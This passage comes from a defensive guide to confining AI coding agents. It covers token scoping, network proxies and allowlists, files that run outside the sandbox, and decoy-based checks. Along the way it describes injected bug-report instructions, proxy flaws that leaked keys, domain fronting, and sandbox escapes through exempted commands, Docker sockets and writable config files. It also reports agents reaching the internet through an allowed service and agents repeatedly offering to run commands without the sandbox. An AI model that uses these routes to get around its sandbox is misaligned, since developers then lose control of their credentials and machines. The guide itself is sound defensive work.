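| 90 days, 40 repositories | 40 | 45 days | 43,200 |
| 90 days, one repository | 1 | 45 days | 1,080 |
| One hour, 40 repositories | 40 | 30 minutes | 20 |
| One hour, one repository | 1 | 30 minutes | 0.5 |

Shortening the token's life does the most to limit a thief, but it doesn't change what the agent can do during its hour. Only a narrower token protects the other 39 repositories from the agent. The measure is crude because it gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as the code behind the live website, and it leaves out how fast a thief can work.

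Bots can find and use a leaked key within seconds. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who planted decoy keys for Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 container images on public registries. In the first round, of 100 images, bots first used the Amazon keys after a median of 51 seconds, and had used all of them within 15 minutes. A one-hour expiry would not have prevented any of these first uses.

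Bots treated the OpenAI keys differently, checking them soon after publication and then mostly leaving them alone for weeks. About a month after the last image went up, someone sent 143 requests with one key in less than a day and used up the account's balance. A one-hour expiry would have prevented that. In the second round, the researchers restricted the permissions of some OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and nobody tried to use those keys to run a model. Public registries are scanned constantly, so a token in a private transcript would probably take longer to find. But the experiment supports limiting both a token's lifetime and its permissions, because each limit stopped something the other didn't.

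Both approaches have drawbacks. A program outside the sandbox has to issue a new token every hour, using a credential more powerful than any token it issues. The agent must not be able to reach that credential or ask for a broader token. A token for one repository also fails when a task involves two, so the developer has to widen the token or split the task. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and a person's approval for actions such as deletion, publication and bulk export. If the agent only needs to read a bug report, a read-only token helps more than a sophisticated proxy.

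### Handling the seven secrets

For the booking website's failing test, the developer could treat the seven secrets on the laptop as follows.

| Secret | Treatment | What the agent's commands can still do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Server key | Block the key file and the SSH agent's socket | Nothing |
| GitHub token | Replace it with a one-hour token for the website's repository, held by a proxy | Anything the new token permits in that repository |
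| Cloud key | Block the file | Nothing |
| npm token | Revoke it and publish from a build server | Nothing |
| Database password | Replace it with the password of a test database | Read and change test data |
| Model API key | Unset the variable for commands | Nothing |
| Tracker token | Limit it to one project, and block the MCP server's configuration file | Nothing directly, but the agent can ask the MCP server to read and write that project's tickets |

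Five of the seven need no proxy or outside service, and most of the work for those five is finding the files. The developer could drop the GitHub token too, by pasting the bug report into the conversation and pushing the finished fix by hand. For a single bug, that is probably less trouble than setting up a proxy, but it becomes tiresome when the agent works on ten issues a day.

The tracker token is harder to secure. The agent needs to read tickets written by customers, some of which may contain injected instructions, and it can write to the same tracker. Even if the token is hidden and limited to one project, the agent could still copy information from a private ticket into one that a customer can read. A read-only token would prevent this, but then the developer has to update the tickets.

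### When the proxy's approval rules fail

The GitHub token in the table is safe from theft only if the proxy sends it to GitHub and nowhere else. Docker Sandboxes keeps the developer's keys on the host, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests. Developers can install kits, packages that set up a particular agent, and some kits come from third parties. On 30 November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in how the proxy handled keys. *CVE-2026-136998*, the notice from Endor Labs, the security company that found the flaw, says a kit the developer had approved once could send a real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker.

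SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that when a developer approved a kit, Docker's software recorded which domains could receive the key, but on later runs it did not verify that the destination was still one of them. An update to the kit could therefore change where the key went without prompting the developer again. The microVM worked as intended, and nothing had to escape from it because the proxy on the host sent the key out itself.

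The log would not have helped much either, since it did not show that the proxy added a key to the request. A developer who used a third-party kit on an affected version can't rule out a leak by reading the log, and should replace the keys if the kit has changed. The flaw affected 13 services and was present from version 0.43.0 until it was fixed in 0.55.0. PCQuest notes that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

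A test like Corvic's would probably have missed this flaw because it checks a fixed configuration, and the vulnerable version of Docker Sandboxes used only the approved destinations as long as the kit stayed the same. To find it, a tester has to approve a kit, change its destination and run the kit again.

Docker had already tightened these rules in two releases, but neither change closed the flaw. Since version 0.51.0, released on 3 November, its proxy has inserted a custom secret only if the developer has named the hosts that may receive it. Claude Code's masking, as Anthropic documented it in October, still falls back to every allowed host. Docker's version 0.54.0 strengthened the check on kit permissions, and Docker warned that users might have to confirm existing permissions again.

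Public vulnerability records for Docker list two more weaknesses in the same proxy, both from October. In one, the proxy and the network code treated capital letters in host names differently, so login tokens could come back to the sandbox unmasked. In the other, the proxy could forward a credential supplied by code in the sandbox alongside the real one, so data in the request might end up in an attacker's account. Code that decides where a credential may go has to handle many such details, and a mistake in any of them can be as serious as a flaw in the virtual machine.

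Claude Code guards against one version of this problem by ignoring masking settings in a repository's own files, because those settings authorize where the proxy may send a real credential. Similarly, outside updates to kits and other add-ons should not be able to change the list of destinations without the developer's approval, since anyone who can change that list can obtain the token.

Narrow tokens also help here, and PCQuest recommends them alongside the update. If a kit had sent an attacker the one-hour token for the booking website's repository, the attacker would have had access to that one repository for less than an hour. With the developer's original GitHub token, the attacker could have copied private code and pushed changes to every repository the token covered until somebody noticed and revoked it.

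## Limiting where the agent can connect

A secret the agent can read does far less harm if it can't leave the laptop, so Claude Code's default file rules depend on the network limit. That limit has to apply even when a request looks legitimate, as one did in Anthropic's test with the AWS keys.

Network limits also depend on file limits. Claude Code has a setting that turns off file isolation but keeps network isolation. Anthropic warns that, with this setting on, a command could change a startup file such as `~/.zshrc`, or Claude Code's own settings, and so widen its access on the next run.

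Neither limit applies to a command that runs outside the sandbox. Git over SSH can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox on macOS, and Anthropic suggests running it outside the sandbox as one fix.

### How a proxy enforces the list

Claude Code sets environment variables that point web tools to its proxy, but a program can ignore them and connect directly, so the sandbox also has to block direct connections. On Linux, Claude Code starts commands in a network namespace with no connection to the developer's network, and a relay carries their traffic to the proxy on the host. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. A program that ignores the variables then fails to connect.

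When the agent runs `npm install`, npm sends the proxy a request to connect to `registry.npmjs.org`. The proxy compares that name with its lists of allowed and denied domains, and either relays the encrypted traffic or returns an error. Plain `ssh` can't reach even an approved host, and neither can anything that doesn't use TCP, such as `ping`.

The same allowlist entry can mean different things in different products. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not `example.com` itself, which needs its own entry or the form `**.example.com`. GitHub says that in the firewall for its Copilot coding agent, a plain domain also covers all its subdomains. In Claude Code, an entry without a port allows every port on that host. A developer who copies a list from one agent to another may therefore allow more connections than intended.

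### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

Claude Code's list of allowed hosts starts empty. When a command needs a new host, Claude Code normally asks the developer, who can allow the host for the session or permanently. A permanent approval also lets Claude's web-fetching tool use the host. Similarly, allowing that tool to read a documentation site also lets shell commands connect to it. The tool follows permission rules rather than the sandbox's list.

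In auto mode, Claude names the hosts that each command needs, and a classifier reviews them along with the command. An approval lasts only until that command ends, rather than for the whole session.

With permission prompts switched off, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands connect to hosts outside the allowlist, which is a poor default for an unattended run. Turning on `strictAllowlist` makes the proxy refuse those connections in every mode.

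Codex starts with no network access for commands. Two settings control what happens when the developer changes that, as OpenAI explains.

| Network access | Network proxy | Result for commands |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off or on | No connections |
| On | Off | Direct connections to any destination |
| On | On | Connections only where the rules allow them |

If a developer turns on network access to install one library and doesn't know about the proxy, every command the agent runs can reach the whole internet. Codex's web search is separate, and by default it returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live.

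OpenAI (2026) describes a configuration for its own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks the text-sharing site `pastebin.com`, and prompts for approval of unfamiliar domains. The configuration also limits web fetches to OpenAI's cache.

The companies' hosted services differ more. Codex's cloud sessions have full internet access while a setup script installs dependencies. The service then removes secrets and, by default, cuts the connection before the agent starts work. A new Claude Code cloud environment can reach a preset list of more than 100 domains. GitHub and connected MCP services still work if the user chooses no network access, because Anthropic routes their traffic separately.

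### Local addresses and cloud metadata

A laptop often runs services that only programs on the same machine can reach, such as a development database or a debugger, and some of them require no password. Cloud servers usually have a metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which can give programs on the server a temporary login to the cloud account. The agent's commands can't reach these addresses directly, but the proxy can because it runs outside the sandbox, so it has to refuse requests for them.

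The owner of a domain decides which address its name leads to and can choose a local one, so checking the name isn't enough. After a name passes Claude Code's list, the proxy looks up its address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to the metadata service or to the developer's own machine. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address it found. It still allows private addresses, such as those starting with 10, which companies use for internal sites. Codex blocks those as well unless the developer makes an exception.

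An attacker who controls a domain might also change its address between the check and the connection, a technique called DNS rebinding. OpenAI describes Codex's check as a best effort that reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Preventing the attack would require connecting to the exact address that passed the check, as Sandlock's supervisor does.

Blocking local addresses is a problem when the booking website's tests need a database on the laptop. On macOS, the developer can allow local connections in Claude Code, but the setting opens every port, including one used by a debugger that could run code outside the sandbox. On Linux, each command has a private local network and can reach only servers that it started itself, so the test script can start its own test database inside the sandbox without an exception to the block.

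### What a hostname check cannot judge

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't distinguish downloading a library from uploading the project's source code to the same host.

The proxy also relies on the site name that the command supplies. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a command can sometimes name an approved site and reach a different one. Anthropic says this technique, called domain fronting, may get past its built-in proxy. Where that risk matters, it recommends a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

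Even a genuine domain may belong to a site that accepts uploads from anyone. OpenAI notes that Codex's domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. Its example profile allows `*.github.com`, which includes GitHub's gist site, where any account holder can post text. The preset list for Claude Code's cloud sessions includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `storage.googleapis.com`. Anyone can rent storage on Amazon's or Google's cloud, including an attacker who wants to receive stolen files.

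An allowlist does little to keep malicious instructions from reaching the agent. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a bug report with a hidden instruction to send the project's latest commit to an outside server. An allowlist would block that server, but if GitHub were on the list, the agent would still read the instruction. If the instruction told the agent to post the commit in a public GitHub comment instead, a hostname check wouldn't stop it.

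### Narrower rules and their costs

A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply rules to each web request because it can read the request's method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for sending data, and the path that identifies the page.

Some tools reject a proxy that decrypts traffic and stop working. The proxy also receives passwords and private code in readable form, so its logs need protection. Claude Code's built-in decryption doesn't filter content, so a developer who wants filtering has to run a custom proxy. Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check don't apply to traffic that goes through the custom proxy, so that proxy has to provide all three.

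Codex's cloud service can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, but also comments and code pushes over the web. Secrets can still leak, because the address in a GET request can hold a password or a key. The limit works well for a site whose incoming requests an attacker can't see, such as a large package registry, but gives no protection if the attacker runs the site.

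Copilot's firewall, like Docker Sandboxes, accepts path rules. A rule for `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` allows that directory and everything beneath it, but not `project-2` on the same server. Path rules need upkeep because they fail when a service moves its files or serves downloads from another host. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request that shows the blocked address and the command responsible. GitHub cautions that the firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps, and that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

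A package mirror is a server that keeps copies of packages and fetches missing ones from a public registry. The agent is allowed to connect to the mirror instead of the registry, and the mirror refuses uploads, so the agent's package traffic doesn't need to be decrypted. Someone has to run and patch the mirror, which is reasonable for a company but a lot of work for one developer.

Often the simplest measure is to download everything the task needs and then disconnect the agent from the network, as Codex's cloud service does. Installation scripts still run with network access during setup, so they shouldn't be able to read secrets. The agent also can't add a library partway through the task without another setup phase.

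### A registry, a code host and a documentation site

Suppose the agent working on the booking website needs the npm registry, GitHub and a payment service's documentation site. The developer could allow all of them by hostname or write a narrower rule for each.

| Destination | What can go out under a hostname rule | Narrower rule | What can still go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm registry | Any file the agent can read, inside a published package, if the command has a publishing token | A read-only mirror, or GET requests only | The names of requested packages, and small amounts of data in addresses |
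| GitHub | Code, comments and gists, wherever the token in use allows | A proxy that serves only the website's repository | Anything the agent writes to that repository |
| Documentation site | Page addresses, and anything the site's forms accept | Cached pages, or GET requests under the documentation path | Page addresses and search terms |

Even though the developer revoked their npm token earlier, a malicious script could still send data out through the registry by using a token from another account. A mirror that refuses uploads blocks this, whoever owns the token. If the mirror allowed only GET requests, npm could still install libraries, but its security audit would probably fail because it has to send the registry a list of the project's packages.

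Access to GitHub is the hardest to restrict because the agent has a legitimate reason to write there. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the GitHub proxy allows GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session and rejects branch deletions. The ordinary commands `gh pr` and `gh issue` also fail because they use a GitHub interface that the proxy blocks.

When Anthropic launched the service in October 2025, it also described a check on the branch, but its current documentation says the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update. To keep the agent from pushing to `main`, a developer therefore needs a branch protection rule on GitHub, which applies wherever the push comes from.

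The documentation site poses little risk of a leak if it only serves pages and the attacker doesn't run it. Its pages could still contain an injected instruction, which a cached copy would preserve. A cache mainly prevents the agent from contacting a live server chosen by an attacker, but cached pages may be out of date, which matters for a payment service whose interface changes often.

The list of allowed connections can stay empty if the developer pushes the fix by hand, installs the libraries before the session and saves the relevant documentation page in the project.

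### Approved services as part of the boundary

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the internet through a package service that their sandbox allowed them to use, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Every approved service becomes part of the sandbox's boundary, because a command that can take control of the service or make it fetch an address gains whatever network access the service has.

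GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends treating any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. For a package mirror, GitLab advises blocking the routes that an installer never uses, such as administration and token renewal. The mirror itself should connect only to the registries it serves, so that someone who takes it over can't reach the rest of the internet.

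A package mirror is easier to monitor than a developer's laptop because its normal traffic is more regular. GitLab describes the mirror's traffic as short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed, and suggests alerts for large outgoing transfers, connections that stay open, and repeated requests for packages that don't exist.

An agent fixing a test is much less likely to attack its package mirror than a model working on a hacking exercise. But a malicious package that the agent installs runs in the same sandbox and can contact the same services. The developer can harden a private mirror against such a package. With GitHub or the public npm registry, the developer can only limit the agent's access, or leave the service off the allowlist when the task doesn't need it.

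## Programs outside the sandbox that act on the agent's files

A sandboxed command can stay within every file and network rule and still cause harm elsewhere on the laptop, because other programs read the files it writes. In a JavaScript project, for example, `package.json` lists commands that npm runs. If the agent changes the test command and the developer later types `npm test` in an ordinary terminal, npm runs the new command with the developer's full permissions. Editors, Git and the agent's own program also read project files and may run commands specified in them.

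*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a July series from the security company Pillar Security, reported seven sandbox escapes and bypasses in four coding products. Nearly all of them relied on a program outside the sandbox using something the agent had written. The series listed five of the seven as fixed.

### What a command sandbox leaves uncovered

Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands that the model runs and any programs those commands start. Anthropic documents what runs outside it.

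| Runs outside the sandbox | What still limits it |
|---|---|
| Built-in tools that read files, edit files and fetch web pages | Permission rules, which Claude Code checks before each use |
| Local MCP servers | Permission rules for each tool call, but nothing on how the server carries it out |
| Hooks | Only the rights of the developer's account |
| Background programs from plugins, and language servers (which check code for errors as someone edits it) | Only the rights of the developer's account |
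| Commands the developer has exempted | Permission rules, prompts or the classifier |
| Failed commands that run again without the sandbox | Usually the developer's approval |

Other products have similar limits. OpenAI notes that Codex's permission profiles govern local commands, while MCP servers, connected apps, browser tools and approved exceptions have their own controls. The agent sandbox in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) restricts only terminal commands, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, sandboxes the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools, but Zed's *Sandboxing* warns that the sandbox has no effect on language servers, the editor's Git client or the developer's regular terminal.

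An agent can sometimes do through the shell what it can't do through its file tools, or the reverse, because the two follow different rules. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 77 of them, rules on the built-in tools did not cover the shell, so an agent that could not open a file with its reading tool could print it with a command. The reports come mostly from GitHub issues, so they show how agents fail but not how often.

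A sandbox fixes that problem by limiting the shell, but it doesn't limit the editing tool, which needs a permission rule, as the Read tool does.

### Exempted commands and approved retries

Some tools don't work inside the sandbox, so Claude Code lets the developer list commands that always run outside it. Claude Code compares the list with the text of the command line, and the line runs outside the sandbox only if every command in it matches. If the list contains only `docker compose *`, then `npm ci && docker compose build` stays in the sandbox, and so does a script that calls Docker.

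This check controls which commands leave the sandbox, but not what they do afterward. Docker Compose, for example, starts containers from a description in a project file. By editing that file, the agent can change what the exempted command does with the developer's full access. Anthropic warns that exempting a language interpreter or a script in the workspace carries the same risk. If a tool only needs one more directory or host, it is safer to allow access to that and keep the tool in the sandbox.

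If a developer has written a rule that lets `curl` commands run without a prompt, the rule also approves retrying a failed `curl` command outside the sandbox, which the developer may not expect. The retry could then download from a host that is not on the allowlist, because the list applies only inside the sandbox. The developer can add a rule that requires a prompt before every such retry.

Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that did not suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or GPU access, and the agent then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox. Repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off entirely. Allowing access to the few extra paths that a project's tests need therefore improves security as well as convenience.

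### Local services that act for a confined command

A confined command can also act through a program that is already running outside the sandbox. Docker's background service is the most serious example, because a command that can reach its socket effectively has root on the host. When the service carries out a request, the kernel checks the service's rights and doesn't apply the sandbox's rules, so the service becomes another confused deputy.

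Zed's sandboxed commands can't open Unix sockets, and Codex's network proxy blocks them unless the developer lists them. Claude Code's optional filter for Linux blocks them too, including the SSH agent's socket. The filter also matters in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, where commands launch Windows programs through a Unix socket. Without the filter, a sandboxed command may be able to start a program on the Windows side.

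On a Mac, applications can control each other through messages called Apple Events. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these by default, but a setting allows them so that commands can open a browser to log in. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can then launch other applications outside the sandbox without prompting the user. Claude Code ignores the setting when it appears in a repository's own files.

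When the agent needs such a service, the best remedy is to give it a separate copy, as Docker Sandboxes do with the Docker service inside each microVM. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the product still has some connections to the host:

- Local MCP servers that the developer registers through Docker's gateway run on the host, and any containers they start use the host's Docker service.
- Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent into the sandbox by default, so any program there can use it to log in or sign data.
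- Programs in the sandbox can put text on the host's clipboard. Docker advises checking the clipboard before pasting after a session with untrusted code.

### Read-only files inside a writable workspace

The agent needs write access to the workspace, so a sandbox can protect configuration files there only by making exceptions. Claude Code keeps its own project settings, hooks and MCP configuration read-only for sandboxed commands, because a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions or add a hook that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. The protection also covers Git's hooks and configuration, shell startup files in the project, and the settings folders of two common families of editors. No setting exempts individual files, so the only way to lift the protection is to turn off file isolation altogether.

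Codex protects fewer files. Barbaste and colleagues found in its source code that it makes the workspace writable and then marks `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only again. OpenAI says that if `.git` is a file pointing to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. Zed protects only Git's data, but does so even when the developer approves unrestricted writing.

The table shows which files sandboxed commands can change by default.

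| File in the project | What runs its contents | Claude Code | Codex | Zed | Docker Sandboxes with a shared folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git hooks | Git, when the developer commits or pushes | Read-only | Read-only | Read-only | Writable |
| The agent's project settings | The agent's program, at its next start | Read-only | Read-only | Writable | Writable |
| VS Code's project tasks | The editor | Read-only | Writable | Writable | Writable |
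| Build files such as `package.json` | npm and similar tools | Writable | Writable | Writable | Writable |
| Build server workflows | The build server, after a push | Writable | Writable | Writable | Writable |

Docker's column looks worst, although a microVM is a stronger boundary than a process sandbox. The microVM protects everything outside the shared folder, but Docker says that inside the folder there is no boundary between the agent's edits and the host's files.

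Developers can protect additional files. One of OpenAI's example profiles makes `.devcontainer` read-only because that folder describes the container an editor will open the project in. Many JavaScript projects keep their Git hooks in an ordinary folder outside `.git`, so developers should protect that folder as well.

NVIDIA is stricter about the agent's own configuration files. It says that only the developer should change them, by hand, and that the agent's program should not even give the developer the option to approve such an edit. This is partly because a malicious hook in a shared repository reaches everyone who clones it. Claude Code's sandbox comes close to this standard for shell commands, but the editing tool follows a separate list of protected files, and a command that runs outside the sandbox can write to any of them.

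Protecting files can also lead the developer to run a command outside the sandbox. If another developer has changed a file in `.claude/skills`, a merge fails because Git can't replace the local copy. Claude may then offer to run the merge again without the sandbox. Anthropic also suggests that the developer run that one Git command in another terminal, which is safer.

Anthropic warns that on Linux, the protection in its sandbox runtime does not cover repositories that a session clones or creates later. Zed has the same gap on Linux, so an agent could create a Git repository in a folder that didn't have one. Developers on Linux should therefore look for new repositories after a session and delete any that the task didn't need.

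### One boundary around the agent, the builds and the tests

The developer can also move the programs that read the files into the sandbox. Pirch and colleagues argue that a sandbox is effective only if it controls all the relevant effects, which it doesn't if a program inside can call on an unconfined helper. They found that launching the whole agent inside one sandbox, as NVIDIA's NemoClaw does, removes most of this concern. Anthropic's sandbox runtime can run Claude Code the same way.

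A developer who runs Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime has to make `~/.claude` writable, because Claude Code keeps its sessions there. But Claude Code also loads settings from that folder. A hijacked session could leave a hook there, and the hook would run outside the sandbox if the developer later started Claude Code without the runtime. Anthropic advises denying writes to the configuration files in the folder and installing the runtime somewhere the agent can't write.

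NVIDIA recommends going further by sandboxing the entire editor and everything it starts, preferably under a separate user account. A development container is a practical way to do much of this. The project's tools run in the container, and the developer runs builds and tests from a terminal there. Commands in a changed `package.json` can then do no more than the agent already could. This is the only one of these defenses that works even if the developer never notices the change.

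How much a container protects the developer depends on what it holds. OpenAI warns that if the developer turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's login. VS Code also trusts a container once the developer connects to it, so it doesn't ask again whether to trust the project. The container should therefore have only the credentials and network access that the builds need. The developer also has to remember to run commands in the container's terminal instead of the host's, since `npm test` looks the same in both.

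### Exporting the changes as a patch

A third defense keeps the agent's changes away from the host until someone has reviewed them. In Docker's clone mode, the sandbox can read the original repository but not write to it. The agent works on its own clone inside the microVM and commits there. The developer then fetches the commits into the host's repository and reads the patch before merging.

Fetching from a clone transfers its commits but not its Git hooks or configuration. In a shared folder, a developer who reviews changes with `git diff` would miss those files, because they never appear in its output. Docker recommends listing the hooks directory separately. `git diff` also omits files that Git doesn't track. VS Code advises inspecting them too, because its own list of the agent's edits leaves out some changes that commands and external tools make.

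Several research systems hold changes back in other ways. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a prototype that copies the project to a temporary directory, works only there and asks the developer to approve each patch before applying it to the copy. The copy protects the original files from ordinary edits, but tests run in it presumably still have the developer's permissions, so the design also needs a sandbox. Sandlock, the process sandbox from Wang and Zheng, can redirect a command's writes to a separate layer. After the command exits, the developer's software can apply the writes, discard them or keep them for later.

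Zhong and colleagues built the same idea into a Linux file system, YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them. It also takes a snapshot around each command, so the agent can see which files the command changed and undo mistakes. The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they stayed in the staging area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with both YoloFS and the ordinary setup, and YoloFS needed fewer responses from the user.

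The three missed cases matter most for review, because a change that looked reasonable to the agent may look reasonable to the developer too. Review is also limited because a patch contains only the project's own files. If a patch adds a library to `package.json`, the reviewer sees the library's name and version but not the code that npm will download and run.

### From the agent's last command to the developer's next one

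Suppose the developer with the booking website runs Claude Code with its sandbox on, in a folder that the host shares. The agent fixes the failing test, but it also follows an instruction injected into the bug report and adds a command to every project file it can write to. The agent then stops, and the developer, unaware of the injection or the added commands, goes back to work.

| The developer's action | What reads the changed files | What it may run | Defense at this point |
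|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a terminal in the project | A shell prompt that displays Git's status | Programs that the repository's Git settings name | Read-only Git settings |
| Opens the project in VS Code | The editor and its extensions | Tasks, tools that the project's settings name, and sometimes project code | Read-only `.vscode`, and reviewing the patch first |
| Runs `npm test` | npm and the test runner | The script in `package.json`, then the tests | Running the tests inside the sandbox |
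| Commits the fix | Git | Hooks | Read-only hooks |
| Pushes the fix | The build server | The project's workflow files | Reviewing the patch before the push |
| Starts the agent again | Claude Code | Hooks and MCP servers from the project's settings | Read-only agent settings |

Claude Code protects certain files, which prevents the agent from adding commands that would run at the terminal prompt, during a commit or in the next agent session. This protection also keeps the agent's shell commands from changing the editor's tasks.

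VS Code opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits tasks, debugging, extensions, terminals and agents, according to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*. Zed says it has a similar mode that holds back a project's settings, tasks, language servers and MCP servers. But the developer in the example trusted this folder months ago, and in VS Code that decision covers the folder and its subfolders no matter who changes the files later. MCP servers in a trusted project can start without a separate prompt. Because Restricted Mode turns off VS Code's own agents, anyone who uses one has already trusted the folder it works in.

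Opening the project outside the sandbox is still risky, even if the sandbox stops the agent from editing a list of protected files. VS Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* notes that a language extension may need to execute code from the project to work. That code can't be on the list, because the agent's job is to edit it.

When the developer runs `npm test` in their own terminal, outside the sandbox, the test script can read the cloud key and send it anywhere. The agent ran the same tests a minute earlier in the sandbox, where they could not write to the home directory or reach an unapproved host. The developer could avoid the risk by asking the agent to rerun the tests in the sandbox or by using a terminal in a development container.

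After a push, the same problem arises on the build server, which runs the commands in a workflow file and has credentials that the laptop may not. For the developer's open-source library, the build server holds the npm publishing token that used to be on the laptop. If the agent pushes its own branch, the workflow may run before anyone has looked at the change.

With clone mode, the developer would start from a list of the files that the agent's commits changed. A fix for one failing test shouldn't need to change a workflow or add a command to `package.json`, so either change would stand out. The developer could then open the agent's branch in a separate folder that isn't trusted in VS Code, read it in Restricted Mode and run the tests in the sandbox before merging. That folder can't be inside one that is already trusted, because VS Code would then trust it too.

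### What a list of protected files can anticipate

Like any denylist, a list of protected files has gaps unless whoever maintains it knows every program that treats a file as instructions, including programs the developer installs later. Zed gives several examples of project files that could run code outside its sandbox and calls the list of such files "almost endless". Its suggestions include turning off language servers that execute project code and using a shell prompt that shows Git's status without running programs from the repository.

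Listing the folders the agent may write to, instead of the files it may not, helps somewhat. In Codex, a developer could make the workspace read-only except for the folders that hold the source code and the tests. The agent could then not change `package.json`, the workflows or any configuration file in the project's main folder, even one nobody had thought to list. It also couldn't add a library or create a new top-level folder without asking. The source code and tests would still run with the developer's rights in an ordinary terminal, so this rule shortens the review but doesn't replace a sandbox for the tests.

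Most developers will still want to share the project folder. Docker's *Architecture* explains that in Docker Sandboxes, changes in a shared folder appear immediately both in the sandbox and on the developer's machine, and the folder has the same path in both, so the file named in an error message is where the developer expects it. The developer can also watch the agent work and correct a line while it continues. Clone mode requires committing, fetching and merging instead, which is a lot of trouble for a one-line fix.

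For a familiar project with the developer present, a shared folder is reasonable if the agent can't write to configuration files and the tests always run inside the sandbox. Clone mode is worth the extra steps for unattended runs or work on a stranger's repository, because the developer can't know afterward what the agent read or why it changed a file. Docker also recommends clone mode for running several agents on one repository, since it prevents them from overwriting each other's work.

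In clone mode, the agent can still open the booking website's `.env`, because Docker mounts the whole repository folder for reading, including files that Git ignores.

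## Testing the sandbox and keeping it on

The developer with the booking website now has file rules, hidden credentials, a network allowlist and read-only configuration files. A misspelled path, a missing package or an exception added months ago can undo any of these protections while the agent keeps working normally. A short test with harmless decoys finds most of these faults.

### Four checks with decoys

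The developer prepares two decoys. One is a text file with a made-up credential, placed in a directory the rules should hide, such as `~/.aws/decoy`. The other is a fake value for the environment variable `NPM_TOKEN`, set in the terminal that will start the agent. (The developer revoked the real token earlier.) The agent then tries four things:

1. Create `~/sandbox-probe`, an empty file outside the workspace.
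2. Print the decoy credential.
3. Print `NPM_TOKEN` and list the names of the other environment variables. Listing their values would copy real secrets into the transcript.
4. Fetch `https://example.com`, which should not be on the allowlist.

The developer should first run all four in an ordinary terminal, where they should succeed. If the fetch fails there, the laptop may be offline, and a failure inside the sandbox would not show that the sandbox blocked it. For the same reason, the agent should also create a file inside the workspace, which should work.

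In Claude Code, the developer has to ask Claude to run the test commands. Anthropic warns that commands typed at the `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude offers to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, the developer should decline. The test result has to come from the command's output, because Claude may refuse to open something that looks like a credential, and that refusal doesn't test the sandbox.

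The developer then repeats the checks through the agent's other routes. They add the same commands to a build script in `package.json` and ask the agent to run it with npm. They ask the agent to repeat the checks with its built-in file and web-fetching tools, naming each tool. They also test every local MCP server that can handle files or fetch pages.

The table gives the expected results for Claude Code with the sandbox on, retries off and a strict network allowlist. The setup also includes a permission rule that denies the Read tool access to `~/.aws`, and a credential setting that removes `NPM_TOKEN`.

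| Check | Shell command | Build script run by the agent | Built-in tool | Local MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create the file in the home directory | Fails | Fails | Needs approval | Succeeds if the server can write files |
| Print the decoy credential | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds if the server can read files |
| Print `NPM_TOKEN` | Prints nothing | Prints nothing | No such tool | The server may have the value |
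| Fetch the unapproved site | Fails | Fails | Needs approval | Succeeds if the server can fetch pages |

The last column looks bad because local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. Any other departure from the table points to a setting.

| Unexpected result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Every check succeeds from the shell | The sandbox is off or couldn't start, or the command ran again outside it | `enabled`, `failIfUnavailable` and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` |
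| The file appears in the home directory | A write exception covers it, or file isolation is off | `allowWrite` or `filesystem.disabled` |
| A shell command prints the credential | No rule covers the path, or an exception reopens it | `denyRead` or `allowRead` |
| Only the Read tool prints the credential | The path is in the sandbox's list but not in the permission rules | Add a permission rule that denies Read |
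| `NPM_TOKEN` has its fake value | Nobody listed the variable | `sandbox.credentials` |
| The unapproved site answers | An earlier approval or a wildcard allows it, or prompts are off | Remove the entry, and turn on `strictAllowlist` |
| The build script succeeds where the shell fails | An exception takes npm out of the sandbox | `excludedCommands` |
| An MCP server reads the credential | The server has the developer's full access | Remove the server, or put the whole agent in a container |
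| Writing inside the workspace also fails | The sandbox is broken or too strict | The dependencies and paths that `/sandbox` lists |

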